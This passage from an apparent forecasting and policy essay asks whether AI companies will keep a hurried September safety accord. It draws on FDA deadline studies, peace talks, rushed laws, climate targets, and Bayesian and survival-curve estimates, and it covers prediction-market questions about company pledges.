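The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure helps people agree. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, which combined earlier studies, found that high time pressure led to more concessions and more agreements. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, a laboratory experiment, it led to more disagreements. These results may be compatible, because time pressure had less effect in the combined studies on negotiators whose opponents were inflexible, and in the experiment it was most harmful to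 pairs whose first proposals clashed. A deadline may speed up agreement between people who are already close and leave the rest with no deal. The Pentagon's three-day ultimatum to Anthropic, on two points where neither side would move, ended with no deal.

Among the pairs who did agree, time pressure made little difference to the opening offers, the concessions or the final settlements, although fewer pairs split the money equally. This finding may not apply to deals with more complex terms, because the bargainers only had to divide a sum of money and had no definitions to get wrong or exceptions to forget.

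### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a closer test of whether hurried experts make mistakes. Until 1992, the agency faced no time limits on its reviews of new drugs. Congress then passed a law under which drug companies pay fees, and the FDA hires more reviewers and commits to deciding most applications by a set date. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the goal in 2008 was to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six for the most urgent drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

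In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, and counted how many in each group later had serious safety problems. The FDA replied that their data contained errors. Carpenter acknowledged some errors, corrected them, added newer data and said the finding still held.

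Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved on deadline, 15 per cent later received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or came off the market, compared with 5 per cent of the other 226. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent.

A threefold difference is large, but these percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If a closer look cleared four of the 13, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard. The argument about errors in the data therefore mattered, because a handful of drugs could change the result.

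Drugs approved at the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. If an early trial hints at heart trouble, reviewers will use all the time they have and approve the drug at the last minute. The same drug might have caused the same trouble after a slower review. But reviewers presumably took even longer over some harder cases and approved them after the deadline, and those drugs are in the group with the 5 per cent rate. That weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

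Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) extended this work in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found, as they had predicted, that approvals piled up just before the deadline, compared with the periods on either side of it and with the same point in reviews from before deadlines existed. The last comparison matters because reviewers might always have tended to finish at about that stage. They again found that approvals from just before the deadline had more safety problems, this time counting safety alerts as well as withdrawals and severe warnings.

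They also offered an explanation based on evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines squeezed the last stage of the review, when officials work out what the label should warn about and how to manage the drug's known risks. Hurried reviewers may therefore have understood the drug well enough but done a worse job of telling doctors how to use it safely. An AI company making a pledge could similarly pick the right danger to worry about, then run out of time to define it, decide who does the testing and close the loopholes. OpenAI's February contract wording, which named surveillance but missed data bought from brokers, fits that description.

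Carpenter and colleagues point out that an agency faces immediate consequences for missing a deadline, and everyone can see that it was late. The consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. Companies at an AI summit face the same imbalance. Journalists can name the companies that have published nothing by the morning of the summit, but someone like Zhu needs weeks of reading to show that a framework published on time was vague.

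The FDA never accepted that the deadlines did harm. In 2008 its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, described them as guidelines and denied that they affected safety. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a more serious challenge to the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the paper left out obvious confounding variables and that its data set contained several clear errors. With clean data and plausible controls, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The critics weren't neutral, since Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had disputed the 2008 study. But Carpenter had already had to correct one data set, and the critics' account of what went wrong is specific enough to take seriously.

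The drug record gives some reason to suspect that rushing makes decisions worse, but it provides no reliable estimate of how much. A forecaster who has heard that deadlines triple the risk should not apply that figure to AI pledges.

The study is still especially useful here because the FDA reviews whatever drugs companies submit, with or without a deadline, so its deadlines can't draw in reluctant participants as a summit's can. If the drug result is real, it probably reflects the quality of rushed work and not a change in who was willing to sign. The effect of rushed work is the harder of the two to isolate in AI. But the study concerns the quality of a decision, and not whether a commitment lasts, since no one at the FDA promised anything and nobody later had to give up money to stand by an approval.

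### Peace talks

Peace agreements are more like pledges. The parties promise restraint, often against a mediator's deadline, and can break that promise by resuming fighting. Talks held under little or no time pressure have consistently led to more durable agreements. Heavy time pressure doesn't necessarily prevent a broad agreement, since talks held under it have produced both broad and limited ones. The advantage of having time also appears in complex negotiations, where we would expect it if haste makes people overlook things.

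This is the most direct evidence from any field that hurried promises are less durable. But mediators don't set deadlines at random. They are more likely to set one when people are dying every day or when the parties have refused to agree for years, and those agreements would be fragile anyway. When two exhausted armies already want peace, mediators don't need a deadline.

The Dayton agreement of 1995 shows how a hurried settlement can last. American mediators kept the leaders of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia at an air force base in Ohio for three weeks in November, and the deal they reached ended the war in Bosnia. Its text includes the country's constitution, which is still in force 31 years later. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce the military terms, and the constitution gives each of the main ethnic groups ways to block changes it dislikes. Many Bosnians want a better constitution,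 so the agreement's survival does not prove that it was carefully drafted. It has lasted because breaking it was dangerous and amending it is very difficult, conditions that do not apply to a safety framework on a company's website.

### Laws passed in a hurry

Legislators often write laws under pressure similar to the kind that produces hurried AI pledges. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, lists reasons that governments fast-track laws through Parliament. Some are political, such as wanting to appear to act quickly after a scandal. Others are fairly harmless, such as having a law in place for a particular event or putting a budget into effect. Governments also use the fast track to correct errors in earlier laws, so one rushed law can lead to another.

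That variety makes it hard to compare fast and slow laws as groups. A budget measure might need changing within a year because the next budget replaces it, while a land registration reform that passed slowly might go untouched for decades. Counting amendments would make the fast law look badly drafted, even if both laws did exactly what Parliament wanted.

Lewallen (2017), in *Why Congressional Republicans may come to regret moving so quickly*, made a good argument that haste leads to mistakes. Writing legislation is a skill, and Republicans were rushing their bill to replace Barack Obama's health care law after Congress had cut the budgets of the offices that help to draft bills. The bill died in the Senate, so nobody found out how many mistakes it contained. If Lewallen is right, the harm from haste depends on who is doing the drafting. A company whose policy team has spent two years thinking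 about biological risk can write a decent rule in a week, but one that has just hired its first safety officer probably can't.

Some hurried laws last. Britain passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 after a series of attacks on children, and the Institute for Government gives it as an example of political fast-tracking. British commentators still use it as shorthand for bad lawmaking, but it has been law for 35 years. Parliament softened it in 1997 by allowing courts to spare some dogs that the original text would have had destroyed, and widened it in 2014 to cover attacks on private property. When ministers wanted to ban another type of dog, the American XL bully, in 2023, they used the 1991 Act to do it. Judging the Act by its number of amendments would make it look less durable than it has been.

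President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The act gave American investigators much wider surveillance powers. Congress knew it was acting fast, and made 16 of the surveillance provisions expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

One of the two exceptions let investigators demand business records. The National Security Agency used this power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which Edward Snowden's leaks made public in 2013. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015 and let the wider power lapse in 2020, but most of the rest of the Act is still law.

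Several things kept the law in place. No member of Congress wanted to be blamed for weakening it just before another attack. The FBI and the intelligence agencies had built their work around the new powers and lobbied to keep them. And a permanent provision stays in force by default, while removing it takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature.

AI pledges lack most of these supports. They are easy to change, and companies rarely contain a powerful group whose budget depends on keeping the restriction. The most important difference, though, is that a safety commitment restricts the company that wrote it. The PATRIOT Act gave the government powers it wanted, and the Dangerous Dogs Act restricts dog owners rather than ministers, so the people who could repeal these laws were not the people they inconvenienced. We should expect a hurried promise to last if its maker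 likes the result, and the long life of these laws is little evidence about promises that their makers come to regret.

### Corporate climate targets

Companies' promises to cut their carbon emissions are much more similar to AI safety commitments. They are voluntary and public, they can become expensive to keep, and companies can usually rewrite them at will. They also have target dates, so outsiders can check whether companies kept them.

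*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9 per cent) failed to meet their targets, and the targets of 320 (31 per cent) disappeared. That leaves 633 (61 per cent) that met their targets.

A target can disappear when a company stops reporting on it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the Finnish airline Finnair, which left its 2020 target out of its financial statements when that year arrived. By then, the airline had set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

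Of the 721 companies that reported a result for their target, 88 failed, or 12 per cent. For each company that openly failed, between three and four stopped reporting on their target. Counting those companies as failures raises the rate to 39 per cent. Some of them may have met their targets, but companies usually publicise good news about the climate. Zhu found a similar preference for silence in the revisions of safety frameworks.

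Even the 61 per cent may overstate how many companies met their targets through their own efforts. Emissions fell around the world in 2020 because of the pandemic. An airline that grounded its fleet, for example, would have cut its emissions whatever it had promised. The pandemic must have helped some firms meet targets they would otherwise have missed.

The media covered only three of the 88 companies that missed their emissions targets. Lu (2025) reports no significant stock market reaction to a missed target, and no significant change in the tone of the companies' press coverage or in their environmental scores. Announcing a target had improved both the coverage and the scores, according to a summary of *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face almost no penalty for missing it. Under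 those conditions, the earlier model of keeping and reneging predicts that companies will keep the promises that turn out to be easy to keep and drop the others, so it is a little surprising that so many kept theirs.

The low penalty may not apply to the leading AI companies, because six famous firms are much easier to watch than a thousand with obscure targets. Anthropic, for example, drew heavy criticism when it dropped its pause commitment. But the penalty may be similarly low for less famous commitments in the same documents, such as how often a company repeats a test.

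Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

The 2020 study doesn't record how long each company took to set its target, so it can't show whether haste made a difference. Companies often announce climate targets around UN summits, and a researcher could compare those targets with ones that companies of the same size and industry announced at other times. With 1,041 companies, this would be a far stronger test than the AI pledges allow.

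### How the evidence compares

| Study or record | Measure of hurry | Outcome | Direction | How well it transfers to AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg, promises in a trust game | None | Whether people act as promised | No evidence on hurry; promises raise cooperation | Poorly: individuals, small sums, no rise in cost |
| Vanberg, switched partners | None | Whether people keep their own and others' promises | No evidence on hurry; people keep their own promises more | Partly: suggests a risk when leaders change |
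| Ederer and Schneider, delayed decisions | None; varies the wait after the promise | Whether people act as promised up to three weeks later | No visible fading | Poorly: the cost of keeping the promise stays fixed |
| *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* | Time allowed for bargaining | Agreement and its terms | More disagreements under pressure; similar settlements | Poorly: nothing to draft and nothing to keep afterwards |
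| *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* | Several kinds of time pressure | Concessions and agreement | More of both under pressure | Partly: helps to explain who signs, not what lasts |
| FDA drug reviews | Approval just before a deadline | Later safety problems | Worse near the deadline, but the FDA's side disputes it | Fairly well for drafting errors, poorly for broken promises |
| Peace talks | Time pressure on negotiators | How long the agreement lasts | Less pressure goes with longer life | Fairly well, but harder conflicts attract more deadlines |
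| Hurried laws (two cases) | Passage within weeks of a crisis | Survival and amendment | Both laws lasted, with changes | Poorly: the laws restrict other people and are hard to repeal |
| Jiang and colleagues, climate targets | None | Target met, missed or vanished | No evidence on hurry; 39% missed or vanished | Well for how voluntary corporate promises end |

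## How a forecaster should weigh a hurried pledge

A forecaster does better to split the pledge into claims that somebody can later check than to ask whether the companies will keep the accord as a whole. A company could, for example, hire its auditor on time and then ignore everything the auditor finds. The forecaster can choose a base rate for each claim and adjust it for the features of the pledge.

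### Splitting the accord into claims

Wang and colleagues, who had to write their own indicators for the 2023 White House commitments, advise governments to state what each commitment is for and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The September accord mostly lacks both, so a forecaster has to supply them. Three claims cover the range from cheap to expensive:

- Auditor: each of the six companies hires an external auditor by 31 December 2026.
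- Standards: each company has minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027.
- Delay: if an auditor reports before a planned release that an important control doesn't work, the company postpones the release until it has fixed the problem.

In Mascellino's account of the accord, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems the auditors find, but the company doesn't have to delay the model's release in the meantime. The claim that it will delay is still worth forecasting, because an audit that can't delay a release protects people much less. The claim starts with "if" because no delay is needed when the auditors find nothing wrong.

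The auditor claim is harder to satisfy because it says "each", so all six companies must hire an auditor on time. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all six do is 0.95⁶, or 74 per cent. The real figure is probably higher, because the same officials are chasing all six companies, which will tend to meet or miss the deadline together.

The forecaster also has to decide what to do if the evidence is secret. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had already kept one document on AI testing private. Internal standards are even easier to keep private. A forecaster might reasonably give a company a 90 per cent chance of having standards by the end of January, but only a 60 per cent chance that anyone outside the company can confirm it.

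### Why the probability falls as the cost rises

In the model of keeping and reneging, a company keeps a pledge if the cost of doing so, c, is no more than the loss from breaking it, r. A forecaster doesn't know r, so

P(keep) = P(r ≥ c)

As c rises, fewer of the possible values of r are large enough, so the probability falls or stays the same. The table shows this for a forecaster who thinks r is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $200 million. The amounts are invented.

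| Claim | Cost of keeping it | Chance the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an auditor | $5 million | 97.5% |
| Write internal standards | $20 million | 90% |
| Delay a flagship release by a month | $150 million | 25% |

The real gap may be wider, because r probably differs among the three. Any reporter could report that a company had no auditor on New Year's Day. But if a company overrules its auditor in private, outsiders may never hear of it, so the penalty may be smallest for breaking the commitment that is most burdensome to keep.

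In 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. OpenAI set up the team, which was the cheaper part of the promise. But according to about half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune (2024), the company never supplied the 20 per cent, and its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. A forecaster who checked on the promise in its first month would have found the team at work and might have marked the promise as kept.

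### Choosing a base rate

The best match for the auditor claim is the Seoul pledge, which also called for one visible product by a fixed date. Six of the 13 companies that had to write a new framework did so on time, or 46 per cent. That rate seems too low for the accord's six signers, because several of the companies that missed the deadline were much smaller. Five of the accord's signers also made the Seoul pledge, and four of those five met it.

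Four out of five signers met the pledge, but that is a very small sample. A common correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 5 out of 7, or 71 per cent. Even that may be too high, since three of the four that met the pledge already had frameworks when they made it.

Reminders from the host don't guarantee that companies will meet a deadline. Before the Paris deadline, the British government's AI Safety Institute invited companies to a meeting to speed up the work (described in its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*), but several signatories still published nothing.

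Hiring an auditor is much easier than writing a framework, though, and the companies agreed to the date only four weeks before it fell due, so they presumably had an auditor in mind. Those differences justify a forecast well above 71 per cent, at about 95 per cent for a typical signer and 80 to 85 per cent for all six together. The standards claim deserves a slightly lower probability, perhaps 90 per cent for each company, mainly because each company decides what counts as a minimum standard.

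Nobody has a record of how AI companies respond to bad audits, so a forecaster has to judge the delay claim by a rougher comparison. In five fairly similar cases, a company's own rules or tests gave it a reason to wait before a launch. The companies went ahead with GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's updated Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so companies held back in two of the five cases, or 40 per cent.

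This is a weak base rate. A watchdog that was looking for failures found the three releases, and the two decisions to wait were unusual enough to make the news. OpenAI made both decisions within two months, when the whole industry was nervous. Google would also object to including Deep Think. Any starting point from 25 to 50 per cent would be defensible.

### Signals that should move the estimate

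The table lists nine features of a pledge that could move a forecast away from the base rate.

| Signal | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost when binding | Pause pledges that companies weakened; OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power | Fairly strong: theory and cases agree | Low for an auditor, high for a delay |
| Specificity | xAI's numerical limit on lying, which outsiders could check and xAI later removed | Strong for spotting a breach, mixed for durability | Exact dates, but undefined "critical areas" |
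| Named enforcer | The Dayton agreement, with NATO troops behind it | Moderate, with few AI cases | None |
| Penalty | Theory; climate targets that companies missed at almost no cost | Moderate | None stated |
| Outside verification | The gaps that Wang and colleagues found in public evidence | Moderate for detecting a breach, weak for preventing one | An auditor who reports to the board |
| Persistence of the original pressure | Google's weapons pledge, which outlasted the protests but not by enough | Moderate, from case reports | A task force that still meets |
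| Signer's record | Scores for the 2023 and Seoul pledges | Moderate | Good for some signers, poor for xAI |
| Published change history | Zhu's comparison of versions | Strong for noticing a change, weak for preventing one | None for the accord itself |
| Hurry | Peace talks; disputed drug reviews; safety frameworks, which lean the other way | Weak | About a week of drafting |

If a pledge sets an exact limit, a forecaster should raise the estimated chance that the company will comply while it is in force, because outsiders can catch a breach. The forecaster should perhaps also lower the estimated chance that the limit will last, because the company has more reason to delete it.

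The accord has no enforcer, but it does have one possible source of penalties. President Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, though that is a different matter from policing the six signers. As Duball points out, Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that pursues companies for misleading the public. The courts may matter more. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that released a model over its auditor's written objection would be handing the next plaintiff a very useful document. (It might respond by hiring an auditor who writes gently.)

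The pressure behind the accord came partly from a run of incidents, and another incident would renew it. The threat of a new federal law is weaker. Trump opposes one, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier congressional report.

Change histories vary a lot in quality. Zhu found that Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision to its scaling policy since version 2.2. Among companies that published only a description of their changes, those that described more separate items left out fewer changes, and it made little difference whether they used a list or an essay. But Anthropic also took down three earlier versions of a companion document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can see Anthropic's list of changes to that document but can't check it.

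These signals overlap, so a forecaster who adjusts fully for each one will count some facts twice. A pledge with no enforcer, for example, usually has no penalty either. If the base rate comes from the signers' own record, as the 71 per cent does, the forecaster shouldn't adjust for that record again.

### How much hurry adds

Hurried pledges could have a terrible record even if hurry did almost no harm. Finding an enforcer and agreeing on its powers takes time, so hurried pledges will often lack an enforcer. Here is an invented set of 200 pledges.

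| | Hurried | Deliberated |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | 8 of 10 kept (80%) | 58 of 70 kept (83%) |
| Not enforced | 27 of 90 kept (30%) | 10 of 30 kept (33%) |
| All | 35 of 100 kept (35%) | 68 of 100 kept (68%) |

In every row except the bottom one, hurried and deliberated pledges differ by three points. A forecaster who saw only the bottom row would think a deliberated pledge was nearly twice as likely to last, but most of that gap exists because 90 of the hurried pledges had no enforcer, compared with 30 of the deliberated ones.

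A likelihood ratio measures how far a feature should move a forecast. It is the share of kept pledges that have the feature, divided by the share of broken pledges that have it. Across all 200 pledges, 35 of the 103 kept ones were hurried, and so were 65 of the 97 broken ones. The ratio is 0.34 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.5, so learning that a pledge was hurried should halve the odds that the company keeps it. Among the unenforced pledges, 27 of the 37 kept ones were hurried, and so were 63 of the 83 broken ones. That ratio is 0.96, so learning that an unenforced pledge was hurried should barely change the odds.

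Hurry might still be why so many of these pledges lack an enforcer. A forecaster doesn't need to settle that, because anyone can read a pledge and see whether it names one. A forecaster can't fill in this table from real AI pledges, since almost none of the hurried ones has had an enforcer.

### One update, worked through

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecaster multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each new feature:

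final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

For the delay claim, the starting probability of 40 per cent gives odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The ratios should reflect only differences between the accord and the safety frameworks that applied to the five launches. For example, the cost of delaying a flagship model is about the same in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds.

All the ratios in the table are judgements, not measurements. The last column shows the final probability when one entry moves to either end of its range and the others stay the same.

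| Input | Best guess | Range | Final probability across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 25% to 50% | 20% to 43% |
| No rule requiring a delay, and no law behind the pledge | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 23% to 45% |
| An outside auditor who reports to the board | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 28% to 39% |
| A government task force that is still paying attention | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 30% to 39% |
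| Hurried drafting | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 28% to 36% |

The best guesses give odds of about 0.67 × 0.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is about 34 per cent using the unrounded figure. It falls to 7 per cent if every input takes its most pessimistic value and rises to 68 per cent if every input takes its most optimistic one. A fair report of the result is therefore "about one in three, and I wouldn't be shocked by one in five", since "34 per cent" on its own leaves out this uncertainty.

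Suppose one of the companies publishes a roadmap in which it promises to hold any release until it has dealt with the auditor's findings. The ratio of 0.5 might then become 1.5, raising the forecast for that company to about 60 per cent. If the forecaster instead learned that lawyers had secretly worked on the accord for six months, the ratio for hurry would go from 0.9 to 1.0 and the forecast would rise to 36 per cent.

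A public question would probably drop the "if" and cover any audit that delays a release before, say, the end of 2027, so the forecast should be much lower. For a single company, if there is a 40 per cent chance that an auditor reports a serious failure before a release, a 34 per cent chance that the company then delays, and a 60 per cent chance that the public learns why, the forecast is 0.40 × 0.34 × 0.60, or 8 per cent. The figure is low largely because the auditors may find nothing serious, which would not be the company's fault.

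### When a pledge is likely to fail

The update gives the chance that a company keeps its word on one occasion. To forecast how long a commitment will stay in force, statisticians often start with a survival curve. If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance that a commitment is still intact after t years is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

If λ, the rate at which commitments are weakened, is 0.3 a year, a commitment has a 74 per cent chance of lasting one year, 55 per cent of lasting two and 41 per cent of lasting three. The frameworks that companies published for the Paris deadline had about 40 weakenings per 100 commitment-years. That makes λ 0.4, which gave a typical commitment a 67 per cent chance of lasting a year.

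The formula treats a dull Tuesday in March as being as dangerous as the week before a launch. A better model adds launches and changes of government separately:

S(t) = exp(−λ₀t) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

Here λ₀ is the hazard in quiet periods, and each q is the chance that a particular event ends the commitment. Take a commitment with a quiet hazard of 0.05 a year. In its second year the company has two difficult launches, each with a 20 per cent chance of ending it. In its third year a new president takes office, with a 30 per cent chance. (The next inauguration is in January 2029, about 28 months after the accord.)

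| | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| With launches and a new government | 95% | 39% |
| Constant rate, estimated from the quiet first year | 95% | 86% |
| Constant rate, chosen to match the third year | 73% | 39% |

Each constant rate is badly wrong in at least one case. The more tempting mistake is in the middle row, where a forecaster assumes later years will be as peaceful as the first. If all six companies keep every part of the accord until next summer, but none has had to choose between an audit and a launch, the forecast for the delay claim should barely change. A single company postponing an important release would be much better evidence.

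Clustering also makes six signatures less reassuring than they look, because a new president who disliked the accord could end it for all six companies at once. A change of government doesn't always end such commitments, though. The 2023 commitments outlasted the Biden administration.

### What forecasters have asked so far

Many of the public forecasts about AI companies are on two websites, Metaculus, which combines its users' estimates, and Manifold, which runs markets in play money. More of their questions are about whether companies will make promises than about whether they will keep them.

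In Metaculus' *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (2023), forecasters estimated how many developers with safety policies before the 2023 British AI summit would say by the end of 2024 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct. The option for one developer resolved Yes, and those for four and five resolved No. In Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), forecasters estimated the chance that at least three labs would jointly promise to limit what their AI can do. Their estimate had fallen to 0.5 per cent ahead of the deadline at the end of 2025. On a related question, forecasters gave a 0.1 per cent chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause in all training above a certain size. OpenAI's partial halt came eight months after that deadline and wouldn't have been broad enough to count.

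The accord itself may cause trouble for an open question. In July 2026, forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, which requires a public commitment to "specific limitations". Two months later the chief executives of Meta and Google signed a promise to ensure that their models don't hack into things. That might be a specific limit on autonomy or a general aspiration. (OpenAI's signature can't settle it, because the company's president signed and not its chief executive.)

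Forecasters have sometimes been far too sure that a company would escape a restriction. In December 2024, the 33 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2026, will OpenAI's commercial operations cease to be governed* put the chance that OpenAI's nonprofit board would lose control of the company at 90 per cent. By November 2025 the figure had fallen to 2.5 per cent, according to a list of related questions beside one by the Metaculus user quinoa (2024). In between, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials had legal power over the change, which makes this one of the few AI cases where a named enforcer seems to have mattered.

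The forecasting question closest to the accord's commitment on auditors is *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), which concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, forecasters gave Yes a 60 per cent chance. A single developer anywhere could produce a Yes by releasing a model without such an evaluation, so the forecast is compatible with all six signers using auditors faithfully.

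Some forecasting questions about a pledge measure something other than whether it was kept. More than 160 people traded in Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, a question about scientific success that resolved No at least seven months before its deadline. A better test would have been whether OpenAI gave the team the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised, but only people inside the company could have resolved that question.

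### When a commitment changes under the question

The most relevant question is Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, a market on whether those rules would delay the company's work on bigger models by a month or more. Traders put the chance at 21 per cent in February 2025. The question is well worded because it fixes the version of the policy by date and names people to settle disputes, starting with the question's author and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, followed by five others.

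One trader asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments and adopted new ones. The author replied that the new ones would count if they were roughly "strictly stronger", but that the answer would be No if they changed in several directions. That rule is sensible, but it gives the same result for a company that kept its rules and never needed to pause as for one that quietly dropped them. Another trader thought Anthropic might pause for a month or two and make a token effort, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem at about 5 per cent.

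A change in a company's terminology can also spoil a forecasting question. Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* was a bet that the system would qualify because of misuse rather than autonomous behaviour. After Anthropic reorganised its policy, the question's creator rewrote the criteria in May 2025 to require Anthropic to claim that a model had passed its threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Three weeks later Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed that threshold, which, read strictly, isn't the claim the criteria required.

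Questions about the next level, ASL-4, have worse problems. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* depends on Anthropic's own reports and on thresholds from its October 2024 policy, one of which the company removed in version 3.0. Few people traded in the market, and it once gave a later deadline a lower chance than an earlier one, which is impossible. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* avoids part of the problem by accepting any equivalent threshold or set of safeguards, and gives a 78 per cent chance before 21 May 2027. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, but FutureSearch didn't count this because the statement was about the company as a whole and named no model. FutureSearch also warns that the question could resolve No if the tiers are renamed, even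 if the models have passed the thresholds.

Silent changes are the hardest case. Forecasters in early 2024 might have been asked whether Anthropic would drop its pause commitment before 2026. Zhu found that Anthropic silently weakened the commitment in October 2024, and the company openly dropped what remained only in February 2026. A judge who relied on announcements and headlines would have resolved the question No, even though comparing the two texts would have given a good case for Yes.

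If a commitment has a 40 per cent chance of being weakened within a year, and companies clearly disclose only 30 per cent of weakenings, a question that depends on their disclosures will resolve Yes only 12 per cent of the time. Watchdogs will catch some of the rest, though often late. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 that the company had removed "safely" from its mission statement. Sam Altman signed that filing, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), on 17 November 2025, so a question about OpenAI's mission that closed at the end of 2024 would have resolved before anybody could read it.

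A question about the accord could avoid most of these problems with wording such as "Before 31 January 2028, will Google weaken any commitment in its roadmap for safety controls, compared with the copy saved on 31 January 2027?" The fine print should define weakening by Zhu's six dimensions and require a named person to compare the texts, whatever Google announces. It should count a move to a non-binding document as a weakening, and use the date of the new text rather than the date somebody noticed it. If Google takes the roadmap down without replacing it, the answer should be Yes.

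## How governance bodies should treat a hurried pledge

When companies offer a safety pledge a week before a summit, the host can accept it, hold out for a better one, or accept it as a draft and set a date for its replacement.

The best reason to accept a hurried pledge is that delay can help those who want a weaker text. In May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI oversight. He signed a similar order less than two weeks later, O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The earlier draft had proposed a 90-day government review of powerful new models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed order allowed 30 days and attributes the delay to industry pushback.

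Some people also prefer self-regulation to law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the September accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

The case for waiting is that a weak pledge can replace something better, because legislators who might have passed a law move on to other business. California waited when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He asked a group of experts for advice and signed a different bill, SB 53, a year later. The new law was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed it further to satisfy opponents, such as cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.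 Waiting probably helped, since a weak law does more than a strong bill that is vetoed, but it didn't produce stricter terms.

Treating the pledge as a draft provides some protection now and keeps the negotiation open. The accord's signers took a small step in this direction in December, when they agreed to dates that the September text lacked. But nobody has set a date for replacing the text itself.

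Suppose, for illustration, that a quick pledge would prevent two serious incidents a year, while a better one would prevent five a year but take a year to negotiate. Suppose also that the talks have a 40 per cent chance of success if the host waits, but only 20 per cent if it accepts the quick pledge as a draft, because the companies would already have had their publicity.

| Choice | Incidents prevented over three years, on average |
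|---|---|
| Accept the quick pledge and stop there | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Wait for the better one | 0.4 × 5 × 2 = 4 |
| Accept a draft that stays in force if the talks fail | 2 + (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 4) = 7.2 |
| Accept a draft that lapses if the talks fail | 2 + (0.2 × 10) = 4 |

On these numbers, waiting beats the better kind of draft only if the host is more than 72 per cent sure of getting the stronger pledge. The last row shows that the result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If the draft then lapses, a company that dislikes it only has to stall for a year to escape it. The draft should therefore stay in force until a new text replaces it.

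The figures in the table favor the quick pledge because they are based on it working for all three years. If it stops working after the first year, accepting it prevents only two incidents, while waiting or using either kind of draft prevents four.

### What the law does to a published commitment

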